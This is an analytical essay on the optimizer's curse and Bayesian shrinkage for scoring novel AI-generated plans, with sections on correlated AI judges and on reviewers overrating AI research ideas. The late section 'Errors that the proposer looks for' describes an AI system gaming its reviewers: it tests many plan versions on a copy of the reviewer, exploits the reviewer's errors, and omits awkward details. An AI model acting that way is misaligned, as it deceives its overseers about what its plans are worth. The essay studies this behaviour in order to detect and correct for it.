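# Building shrinkage priors for novel AI-generated plans

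## What the correction does and what it needs to know

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be worth less than its score. It appears whenever someone estimates the value of several options, with some error in each estimate, and picks the one with the highest score, even if the estimates are not too high in general. The top score in a long list usually reflects both merit and a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a Bayesian remedy, a kind of "disciplined skepticism" in which the chooser first pulls every score toward the value they would have expected of such an option without a score. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage, and they call the distribution of values expected beforehand the prior.

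An AI model can draft hundreds of research proposals or business plans in the time a committee needs to read one. A person or another model then scores the drafts and picks the one that scores highest. Some of these plans are unlike anything anyone has tried, and for those, scores are least reliable and a prior is hardest to find.

### Why the winner disappoints

A plan's true value, μ, is what the plan would be worth if someone carried it out, measured on a stated scale such as dollars or lives saved. Smith and Winkler think of it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The score, V, is the evaluator's estimate before the plan is carried out, perhaps after a $50,000 study. The evaluation error is V − μ.

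*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the examples Smith and Winkler used to introduce the effect. The first has three options, each worth zero. Each option's score has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), so each score averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the highest-scoring option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, even though each estimate is unbiased. With ten such options, the highest score averages 1.54.

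The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because there is no better option to find. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the disappointment figures they first printed for this case came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When Δ is 1, the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. When Δ is 3, the evaluator picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. The curse therefore fades as the options separate, but much more slowly than it did in the original figures.

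The general proof takes two lines. Let k be the plan with the highest score and t the plan that is truly best. Then V_k is at least V_t, because k won, and μ_k is at most μ_t, because t is best. It follows that

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_t − μ_t.

If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, since the true values alone determine which plan t is. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the top score always belongs to a truly best plan.

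### The two inputs and the normal model

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes the remedy in Smith and Winkler's own terms. The decision maker assigns a prior to the true values, and describes the accuracy of the scores by a second distribution, that of the scores given the true values. Bayes' rule combines the two with the observed scores, and the decision maker ranks the options by the resulting averages. Each average is a corrected estimate: the expected true value given the score. The procedure thus needs a prior and an error model. Ben-Haim's notes follow the recipe with the obvious question: "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function.)

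The normal model is the simplest case. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that each score equals the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the density of μ given a score V is proportional to

exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2σ²].

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the result is again a normal distribution, and its mean sits at its peak. At the peak the two pulls balance:

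(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ².

Solving for μ gives (τ²V + σ²m)/(τ² + σ²). With the shrinkage weight w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), this becomes

corrected estimate = wV + (1 − w)m.

The variance of the scores is τ² + σ², so w is the fraction of that variance that reflects real differences between plans. If the evaluator's errors are tiny compared with those differences, w is near 1 and the correction barely changes the scores. As the errors grow much larger than the differences, w approaches 0 and every corrected score ends up close to m. The uncertainty that remains about a plan's true value after the correction has variance wσ².

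People already use this formula on the output of AI searches. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent-guided search for better prompts that promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain in each cycle. The paper shrinks those gains with the same weight. The correction was large because the measurement noise was larger than the spread of true effects.

The model above gives each plan its own error, but real errors often have a common part too. In Smith and Winkler's example, rival schemes for developing one oil field all depend on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. A common error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't favor one scheme over another or add to the curse. But if the evaluator's scores share a bias b, the formula adds wb to every corrected estimate unless someone measures b and subtracts it.

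### One hundred plans

How large is the disappointment without any correction? Write κ_N for the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. The N scores are draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation √(τ² + σ²), so the best score averages m + κ_N√(τ² + σ²). The true value behind a score averages wV + (1 − w)m, so behind the best score it averages m + wκ_N√(τ² + σ²). Subtracting gives

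average disappointment = (1 − w) κ_N √(τ² + σ²).

κ_N equals N∫xφ(x)Φ(x)^(N−1)dx, which can be evaluated numerically, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. It grows very slowly with N. The popular approximation √(2 ln N) is not accurate enough at practical sizes. For 10,000 draws it gives 4.29, while the correct value is 3.85. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) advises against using it "unless n is fantastically large" and suggests Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5615/N) instead, which gives 3.86 for 10,000 draws.

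In a batch of 100 AI-generated plans with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the plans' true values vary about as much as the evaluator errs, so w is one half. The best score averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, and that plan's true value averages 1.77. The same inputs give the following results for other batch sizes.

| Plans compared (N) | κ_N | Average best score | Average true value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
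| 30 | 2.04 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The last column keeps rising, so asking for more plans helps in this model, but the benefit is smaller than the increase in scores. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 adds 1.90 to the chosen plan's promised value and 0.95 to the value it delivers.

### Why the number of plans drops out

The correction does not need N as an input, even though the disappointment grows with N. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the argument step by step. A plan's corrected estimate is, by definition, its average true value given the scores. The scores also determine which plan wins, so the winner's true value, averaged over everything still unknown, equals the winner's corrected estimate. This holds for every set of scores and therefore on average over all of them. The residual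 disappointment, meaning the average amount by which the chosen plan still falls short of its corrected estimate, is zero for three plans and for 10,000. A larger batch tends to produce a higher top score, and the formula subtracts more from a higher score.

The statistician Philip Dawid made the general point in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it does not matter whether someone chose the quantity in advance or because it looked good. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, retells Stephen Senn's example about drug compounds. The prior has variance 1 and the errors have variance 4, so w is one fifth. If the best result is y, the corrected estimate for that compound is y/5, however many compounds there were.

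The correction's guarantee holds on average over the plans that the prior describes, not at each level of true value. In the 100-plan model, a plan truly worth 3 gets a score of 3 on average but a corrected estimate of only 1.5. Smith and Winkler would call this a matter of proper conditioning. Raw scores are unbiased given the true values, but the decision maker knows only the scores, and the corrected estimates are unbiased given those. This seems right to me, because the average true value among all plans that score 3 is 1.5. Still, the correction will underestimate the rare brilliant plan, and someone looking for such plans should know that.

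The other qualification concerns scores that never reach the reviewer. In Yekutieli's illustration, students' ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their exam results have an error of standard deviation 1. Students pass if their result is above zero. If the exam filters out the students who fail, a student with a result of 1 has an expected ability of 0.5, which matches the formula. But if each student's ability stays fixed and the result comes only from the range above zero, as if the student resat the exam until passing, a student with a result of 1 has an expected ability of 0.10. Similarly, an AI system that discards whole plans with poor scores does not harm the correction, provided that the prior describes the plans before any are discarded. A system that resubmits one plan until it gets a good score, and forwards only that score, harms it badly, because the error model no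 longer describes the scores that arrive.

### Why a flat prior does nothing

A flat or extremely wide prior does little or nothing to correct the raw score, though it can seem a natural choice for an unprecedented plan because it favors no value over any other. As τ grows, w approaches 1 and the corrected estimate approaches the raw score. With a flat prior, the buyer of the best of the 100 plans expects 3.55 and gets 1.77, the same as with no correction.

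According to the proof, the correction leaves zero disappointment, but with a flat prior it leaves all of it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why. The proof averages over true values twice, once when the analyst computes the corrected estimate and once when the plans are drawn. The two averages cancel only if the analyst's prior matches the actual distribution of true values. If true values really did vary enormously, there would be little to correct. The disappointment formula can be written as κ_Nσ²/√(τ² + σ²), and with a true τ of 10 instead of 1 it gives only 0.25 for 100 plans. Adopting a flat prior therefore amounts to a strong claim, that the plans differ so much in value that the evaluator's errors hardly matter, which makes it an odd choice for an analyst who knows little about the plans.

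Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, make the same point about selection in general: priors usually considered non-informative carry critical information when only the striking results are reported. A simulation by Yekutieli shows how easy this problem is to miss. He drew 100,000 quantities, most close to zero, measured each with an error of standard deviation 1, and selected the 932 most extreme measurements. With a flat prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all 100,000 quantities, but for only 65.4% of the 932 selected. With the true prior, they contained it for 95.3% of the 932.

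### What changes in the decision

If all the plans have the same σ and the same prior, the corrected estimate increases linearly with the score, so the ranking doesn't change. The plan that scored 3.55 is still the best choice of the 100 after the correction lowers its estimate to 1.77.

The correction also doesn't help anyone pick a better plan. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the overestimate of the chosen option from regret, the value lost by not choosing the truly best one. In the 100-plan example, the best plan is worth 2.51 on average and the chosen plan 1.77, so the average regret is 0.73 (from unrounded figures). Regret depends only on which plan is chosen, and equal shrinkage doesn't change that choice, so only better evaluation would reduce it.

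The correction does change the plans' estimated values, and therefore how they compare with an option outside the batch. Berman and colleagues call one version of this the champion-challenger problem, in which an organization already has something that works and must decide whether to switch to the winner of a test. Suppose the current program is known to be worth 2.5. A winner with a raw score of 3.55 looks like a clear improvement, but its corrected value of 1.77 is lower than the current program's. In general, a plan beats an alternative of known value c only if its raw score exceeds m + (c − m)/w, which is 5 in this example.

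Doing nothing is the most common alternative. If doing nothing is worth zero and m is also zero, shrinkage never reverses the choice, since half of a positive number is still positive. Shrinkage can reverse it when carrying out a plan has a downside that the score leaves out, or when the typical plan does harm. With m = −1 and the same w, a plan must score above 1 to beat doing nothing.

When the errors are unequal, the correction can change the ranking. A plan that scores 3 with σ = 2 has a weight of 0.2 and a corrected estimate of 0.6, while a plan that scores 1.5 with σ = 0.5 has a weight of 0.8 and a corrected estimate of 1.2. A reader's comment below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. A tenth box has an accurate label of 50.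 The highest label among the nine happened to be 60, so choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* also warns that ranking by raw estimates can distort the choice as well as the forecast. With the right prior and error model, choosing by corrected estimates yields at least as much true value on average as choosing by raw scores.

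### What is different about novel plans from an AI

In the usual applications, both inputs can be estimated. An online experiment has a standard error for every variant it tests, and a company that has run many experiments can see how much their true effects tend to vary. *SAGE* used measured gains with known standard errors. Someone with 100 unprecedented plans has few or no outcomes of comparable plans, and the scores alone give only the sum τ² + σ², not how it divides. Scores with a variance of 2 fit the running example, where τ² and σ² are both 1 and w is 0.5, but they fit equally well with τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 1.8, where w is 0.1 and the winner's 3.55 shrinks to 0.35. Distinguishing these cases requires other information, and *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* is among the critiques that question whether Bayesian corrections are realistic when the uncertainty is this poorly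 understood.

The other difficulty is the evaluator's error. In an experiment, σ is sampling error, and more data reduces it. Errors in judging a plan come mostly from failing to understand it, and an AI system may understand its own proposal better than the people or models that review it. Such a reviewer can overrate a plan with a flaw too subtle to notice, or underrate a good plan whose reasoning is too hard to follow. These errors may well be largest for the most novel plans, in which case σ, and therefore w, would need to vary from plan to plan. If one model writes all the plans and one reviewer scores them, a gap in the reviewer's knowledge can also raise every score at once.

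## Measuring how wrong the evaluations are

Anyone building the correction should measure the evaluation error before looking for a prior, because most methods for estimating the spread of true values start by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores. Underestimating the error therefore makes the evaluator look more reliable than it is and makes the plans seem to differ more than they do.

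### Three parts of the error

Suppose a judge, either a person or an AI model, reads the same plan twice and scores it 6 and then 7. The difference is noise, which changes from one reading to the next. Suppose the judge also overlooks a legal obstacle that would sink the plan, and overlooks it on every reading. That error belongs to the plan, and rereading never reveals it. Finally, the judge may be too generous to every plan in the batch, which is the shared bias b. Together,

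V = μ + b + s + e,

where s is the error tied to the plan and e is the noise of one reading. Both average zero over the batch, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_e, so σ² = σ_s² + σ_e². Averaging k readings reduces the error variance to σ_s² + σ_e²/k, which never falls below σ_s².

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, estimates the separate parts of measurement error from designed experiments. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to AI ratings of language learners' responses, with separate variances for runs, prompts and models. The tutorial distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the responses, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all scores up or down. Only the relative error needs to be small when choosing within a batch of plans, but the absolute error must also be small when comparing the winner with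 an existing program.

| Procedure | What it identifies | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores each plan several times | σ_e², and the sum τ² + σ_s² | How that sum divides; b |
| Several judges with independent errors score each plan | τ² and each judge's σ² | Any bias common to all the judges |
| Several judges with correlated errors score each plan | The part of the error on which they differ | The error they share on each plan; b |
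| Someone carries out a random sample of plans | b and σ² | Errors in measuring the outcomes |

### Scoring the same plan again

An analyst with only one score per plan cannot tell how much of it is noise (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). Repeated scoring makes the noise measurable, but the amount varies greatly between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance was noise between repetitions. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. This produced a reliability coefficient of 1.000, but a consistently inaccurate judge would have produced the same coefficient.

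*The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the other 55.3% of the variance to real differences in quality, but repeated scoring cannot show that, because the remainder is τ² + σ_s², which includes stable mistakes as well as real differences. Take the 100 plans from the previous section, with τ = σ = 1, and suppose that half of the error variance is noise. An analyst averages ten readings per plan, finds that the remaining noise has a variance of 0.05, and treats that as the whole error. The averaged scores have a variance of 1.55, so the analyst sets w to 1.50/1.55, or 0.97, when the correct weight is 1/1.55, or 0.65. The analyst therefore expects the top-scoring plan to have a true value of 3.02, but it is 2.01 on average.

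Changing the wording of the scoring instructions reveals somewhat more error than repeating them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* therefore crossed 210 responses with three phrasings, which gives a usable error estimate even for a judge that never changes its score under a fixed prompt. But some errors survive rewording. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance exam questions in many variants, with reordered options, paraphrases, translations and irrelevant additions. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across variants, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Nobody reviewing plans would notice errors like these, because plans have no answer key to check against.

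### Asking several judges

A second judge can expose mistakes that the first one makes consistently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, found that each judge's scores were precise but biased in their own direction. Repeating the scoring with one such judge "sharpens a biased estimate", but a second judge with a different bias will disagree with the first.

Suppose two judges score every plan, and their errors E₁ and E₂ are independent of each other and of the true values. Then

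V₁ = μ + E₁ and V₂ = μ + E₂.

The two scores share only μ, so their covariance across plans equals τ². Subtracting τ² from the variance of each judge's scores gives that judge's σ². If both sets of scores have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, then τ² = σ² = 1 and w is 0.5. If the covariance is only 0.2, w is 0.1. A single set of scores, as in the previous section, would not distinguish these two cases.

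The same design can recover whole distributions, not only variances. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) states the classical result, which Kotlarski published in 1967. If μ, E₁ and E₂ are independent, E₁ averages zero, and the characteristic functions of all three (their Fourier transforms, roughly) are never zero, then the joint distribution of the scores determines all three distributions. The proof rests on one ratio. Because E₁ averages zero and is independent of the rest,

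E[iV₁ exp(iuV₂)] / E[exp(iuV₂)] = φ′(u)/φ(u),

where φ is the characteristic function of the true values. The second judge's error appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The right-hand side is the derivative of log φ, so integrating it gives φ, and φ determines the distribution.

The lemma assumes that E₁ averages zero because this cannot be checked from the scores. If every plan were worth one point less and both judges were one point more generous, the scores would be the same. Scores from two judges therefore separate value from error only up to a constant, which includes the judges' shared bias. The condition on characteristic functions also excludes any distribution with finitely many values, such as whole-number scores from 1 to 10, although a 2012 extension by Evdokimov and White relaxes this condition. Bounded scales are also a problem because they make the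 error depend on the value. For example, a judge cannot overrate a plan that deserves a 10.

Reviewers also need both judges' scores. If a system forwards only the higher score, the error in that score depends on both judges' errors. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) explains that the classical argument no longer applies to such data and develops another.

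### Judges that make the same mistakes

If the judges' errors have correlation ρ, the covariance of their scores is τ² + ρσ². An analyst who uses this covariance to estimate τ² mistakes the shared error for real differences between plans. Correcting the estimate requires knowing how large ρ is for AI judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the standard. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. When k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 2.18 for this panel. At the same correlation, adding more judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with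 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Forecasting is closer to judging plans, because forecasters also estimate something that has not happened yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.771, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from the events rather than the models, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

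In the 100-plan example, a ρ of 0.39 would lead the analyst to set w to about 0.70 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.47 from the winner. With a ρ of 0.77, the analyst would set w to about 0.89 and expect 3.14. The winner delivers 1.77 in both cases.

Using judges from different companies helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The share also depends on each model's own error rate, which pairing across families did not reduce. Using more accurate models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large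 Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

Could a cleverer analysis of the scores find the shared error? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it could not without further assumptions. Take any quantity h that varies from plan to plan and averages zero. Add h to every plan's true value and subtract it from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two situations apart. If each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u, then the average of J judges has error variance

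Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the average squared disagreement around the panel's mean depends only on Var(u). A panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

Logical checks reveal part of the error that judges share. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "x > y" and "x < y". If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. A reviewer could ask each judge, in separate sessions, whether a plan will beat the current program and whether it will fail to beat it. The method misses errors in which judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and most mistakes made by a judge trained to be consistent will be of that kind.

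### Comparing scores with outcomes

Carrying out some plans and comparing their scores with the results measures the error directly. Across these plans, the mean of V − μ estimates b and the variance of V − μ estimates σ². With n plans and normal errors, the standard error of b is σ/√n and the relative standard error of σ is about 1/√(2n). For 24 plans, these are about 0.2σ and 14%.

*Wrong Together* (2026) used language models to simulate how people in different countries answer questions, and 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators. Correcting each question by the error observed in other countries, where the outcomes were known, reduced the average absolute error from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction shifted all the simulators equally, so their disagreement did not change.

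The analyst should choose the plans at random, or at least by a rule that ignores the scores. If an organization carries out only its highest-scoring plans, it can't separate the optimizer's curse from the shared bias. In the 100-plan example, those plans would fall short of their scores by 1.77 on average even though the shared bias, b, is zero.

Outcomes are usually noisy too. A good plan can fail because of a recession, and the people who assess the results make mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the outcome measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They address this by adding a second outcome measure with independent noise. If Y₁ = μ + η₁ and Y₂ = μ + η₂, then V − Y₁ and V − Y₂ share only the evaluator's error, so their covariance equals σ². Two similar AI models would make poor outcome measures here because their errors would probably not be independent.

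### What happened when experts carried out AI ideas

The most informative comparison so far is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which collected proposals for new ways of prompting language models, 49 from human experts and the rest from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI ideas as more novel.

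For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea within a preferred topic, could change experimental details but not the method, and spent 103 hours on average before writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the mean ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 and the correlation (r) between the early and late ratings of the same ideas.

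| Rating | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after | r, AI | r, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. It is less clear whether the AI ideas ended up worse, because the final differences were not significant when each idea counted as one data point.

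Effectiveness is the closest measure here to a plan's true value. If early and late ratings vary about equally, the correlation between them estimates the shrinkage weight w, because noise in the late ratings does not bias the slope of a regression on the early ones. That would put w at about 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. But with 24 ideas, a 95% interval for the AI estimate runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and the human estimate is no more precise. The data are therefore consistent with early reviews being either nearly useless or moderately useful.

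Part of the fall has ordinary explanations. Some proposals called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save money, and one relied on a dataset that did not exist. Dropping the six AI ideas with replaced evaluations did not change the conclusions. The late reviewers also considered problems such as weak baselines and high computing costs, which the early reviewers had mostly ignored.

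Selection is another possible explanation. The agent had generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and an AI ranker picked the best. The optimizer's curse applies first to the ranker's own scores. The human reviewers rated the ideas afresh, so selection inflated their ratings only to the extent that they made the same errors as the ranker. Their ratings hardly agreed with the ranker's, which separated the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from their bottom quarter with 53.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In a normal model this implies a correlation of about 0.07, and picking the top 7 of 200 ideas with such a ranker would raise the reviewers' effectiveness ratings by about 0.2 points. The accuracy figure rests on only about 70 ideas, so the correlation could be as high as 0.3, which would raise the ratings by 0.8 points. The figure may also understate the agreement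 over the full 200, because the ranker had already selected the AI ideas in the test.

Luck in the assignment probably mattered more. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average early effectiveness rating of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for all the human ideas. Because early ratings predicted late ones so poorly, most of these differences would have disappeared on their own. Measured from the full averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3. Subtracting a further amount for the ranker leaves an AI drop of 0.6 to 1.2 points. Luck and selection therefore account for roughly one third to two thirds of the original 1.88, and the rest seems to come from reviewers overrating AI proposals in particular.

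The reviewers' shared bias on the 19 human ideas was 0.05, too small to seem worth correcting, but the same kind of reviewers, using the same form, overrated the AI ideas by 1.88. An error model fitted to human proposals can therefore fail badly for AI proposals, even if the judges and the questions stay the same.

### Do newer models change the picture?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the 1.88 may no longer hold. No replication with newer models seems to have appeared. *IdeaAnchor* (October 2026) still cites Si and colleagues' result and leaves carrying out its own generated ideas to future work.

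AI proposals still seem to be a separate population from human ones, though the evidence is indirect. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. A reviewer's record on human proposals therefore contains few examples of the kind that models propose most, although this difference does not make the AI ideas worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared six models with human research communities, found that the quality gap centered on execution.

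Judging ideas from text alone is also difficult. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), an AI judge compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. It preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, even with access to the literature. The error may also grow with novelty. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports that the HindSight study found that ideas an AI model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. Matching later research is an imperfect measure of value, since a truly original idea might match nothing for years. Still, anyone with outcome data should check whether the error rises with novelty before using one σ for all plans.

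### The error at the selected plan

An evaluator can also be accurate on average but very wrong about the option it selects. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined studies that fit a predictive model to past data and use it to find a better policy. Of 55 such papers in *Management Science*, 53 also used a model to estimate the policy's benefit. Their usual defenses were that the model was accurate, stable and well calibrated, that it was flexible enough to represent the true relationship, that the past data came from random assignment, and that the policy was chosen using one half of the data and evaluated using the other. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which all of these conditions hold and the model still overestimates the benefit by an arbitrarily large amount.

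Suppose, as a simplified case, that an evaluator scores every kind of plan correctly except one, which it overrates by 100 points. If that kind made up one in a million past plans, the root-mean-square error on past plans is only 0.1. But an optimizer that can choose any kind of plan chooses that one, and its score is wrong by 100. If the overrated kind were a hundred times rarer and the mistake ten times larger, the root-mean-square error would still be 0.1. A second evaluator trained on separate data doesn't help if it overrates the same kind of plan. In the paper's examples, this shared error comes from a model too simple for the true relationship, or from regularization, which pulls estimates toward zero where data are scarce.

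The effect can be large in realistic settings. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment would achieve. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The published gains may still be partly real, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that do not depend on a predictive model.

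Such estimates use only the past cases in which the actual decision matched the new policy, and an unprecedented plan has no such cases. A random sample of plans will also usually miss a rare kind that the evaluator greatly overrates, so it makes sense to carry out or closely examine some high-scoring plans as well. The analyst should keep the two groups separate, because the errors among high-scoring plans overstate the average error. If rare large errors are a real possibility, the error model should also have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

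### Errors that the proposer looks for

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but some proposers look for errors to exploit. A system that aims for a high rating, regardless of whether the plan works, benefits from every reviewer mistake that raises the rating. Training a model on reviewers' ratings can produce similar behavior without any intent on the model's part, because training reinforces whatever raised the rating, including confident language or the omission of awkward details.

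Suppose an AI system writes 100 equally valuable versions of each plan, tests them on a copy of the reviewer, and submits the one with the highest score. The reviewer's error on each version is independent, has a standard deviation of 1, and stays the same when the reviewer reads that version again. The errors of the submitted versions then average 2.51, with a standard deviation of 0.43. An analyst who still assumes b = 0 and w = 0.5 will value a typical plan at 1.25 when it is worth zero, or at 1.93 if the system wrote 10,000 versions of each plan. Scoring the submissions again won't expose this bias, because the errors repeat. The size of the bias depends on how many versions the system tried, which the analyst may not know.

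Afrin and Shihab's limits on the overestimate also cover a proposer that learns from earlier scores, but only if, given everything the proposer has seen, the errors on each new proposal still average zero and have no heavier tails than before. A proposer that notices which arguments the reviewers overrate and reuses them violates that condition.

Every reviewer probably overrates some possible plan, perhaps one whose text is written to mislead. A very capable proposer is more likely to find that plan, and would prefer it to an honest one if it aimed only at the rating. Checking a plan may generally be easier than inventing one, but this is much less clear for plans designed to defeat the particular check. The Bayesian correction has the same problem, because it relies on a prior and an estimate of σ for each plan, and a wide enough search will find plans for which those are wrong.

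The argument is weaker when the search is small or when the proposer cares about the outcome. Someone choosing among three research projects will sometimes misjudge one, but none of the projects is likely to have been designed to deceive them. An analyst can partly test how far an AI system aims for high ratings by comparing scores with outcomes before and after the system gets access to the reviewers' ratings. If the gap between scores and outcomes widens, error estimates from the earlier proposals no longer apply to the new ones.

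## Deciding what an unprecedented plan should be compared with

The correction requires a prior as well as a measurement of σ. The prior's mean m and spread τ have to describe some set of plans. For a plan unlike anything anyone has tried, it isn't obvious which set to use, and some critics doubt that a suitable one exists.

### The argument that no prior is available

In its simplest form the argument has two premises:

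1. An analyst can trust a prior only if it comes from the outcomes of comparable cases.
2. A plan beyond human ability is not comparable to any past case.

If both are true, nobody can make the correction for such a plan.

Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) gave a version of this argument in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He had worked for about two and a half years at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, where he was mostly responsible for its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precisely measured outcomes. But for most philanthropic decisions, he writes, "the necessary data doesn't exist." Few programs have been rigorously evaluated, and many causes are too new to have a record.

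He calls the correction a wrong-way reduction, David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people usually don't have. One way to supply it is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, which Christian Smith says works in some cases but not others. If a friend is waiting one block away and you don't know in which direction, you can treat left and right as equally likely and find her soon enough. But suppose a vitamin has large benefits at one dose and a charity wants to give three times as much. Assigning 50% to each of two shapes of the dose-response curve tells you nothing about the vitamin, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

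### Why Muehlhauser and Karnofsky adjust anyway

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward" and tells readers to combine their estimates with an appropriate prior. It doesn't explain how to find one, and a reader commented that the choice wasn't obvious. Muehlhauser's argument rests on the mathematics, which Christian Smith doesn't dispute, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing data.

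Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, takes that problem more seriously in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He starts with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with v reviews averaging R therefore got

v/(v + 10) × R + 10/(v + 10) × 3.66.

BeerAdvocate uses the same shrinkage formula, which gives a beer 3.97 after three five-star reviews and 4.88 after a hundred. In the normal model, the 10 in this formula would be the variance of a single review divided by the variance between beers, a ratio that a site with millions of reviews could estimate. Karnofsky notes that BeerAdvocate offered no justification for the number, and that the site's rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

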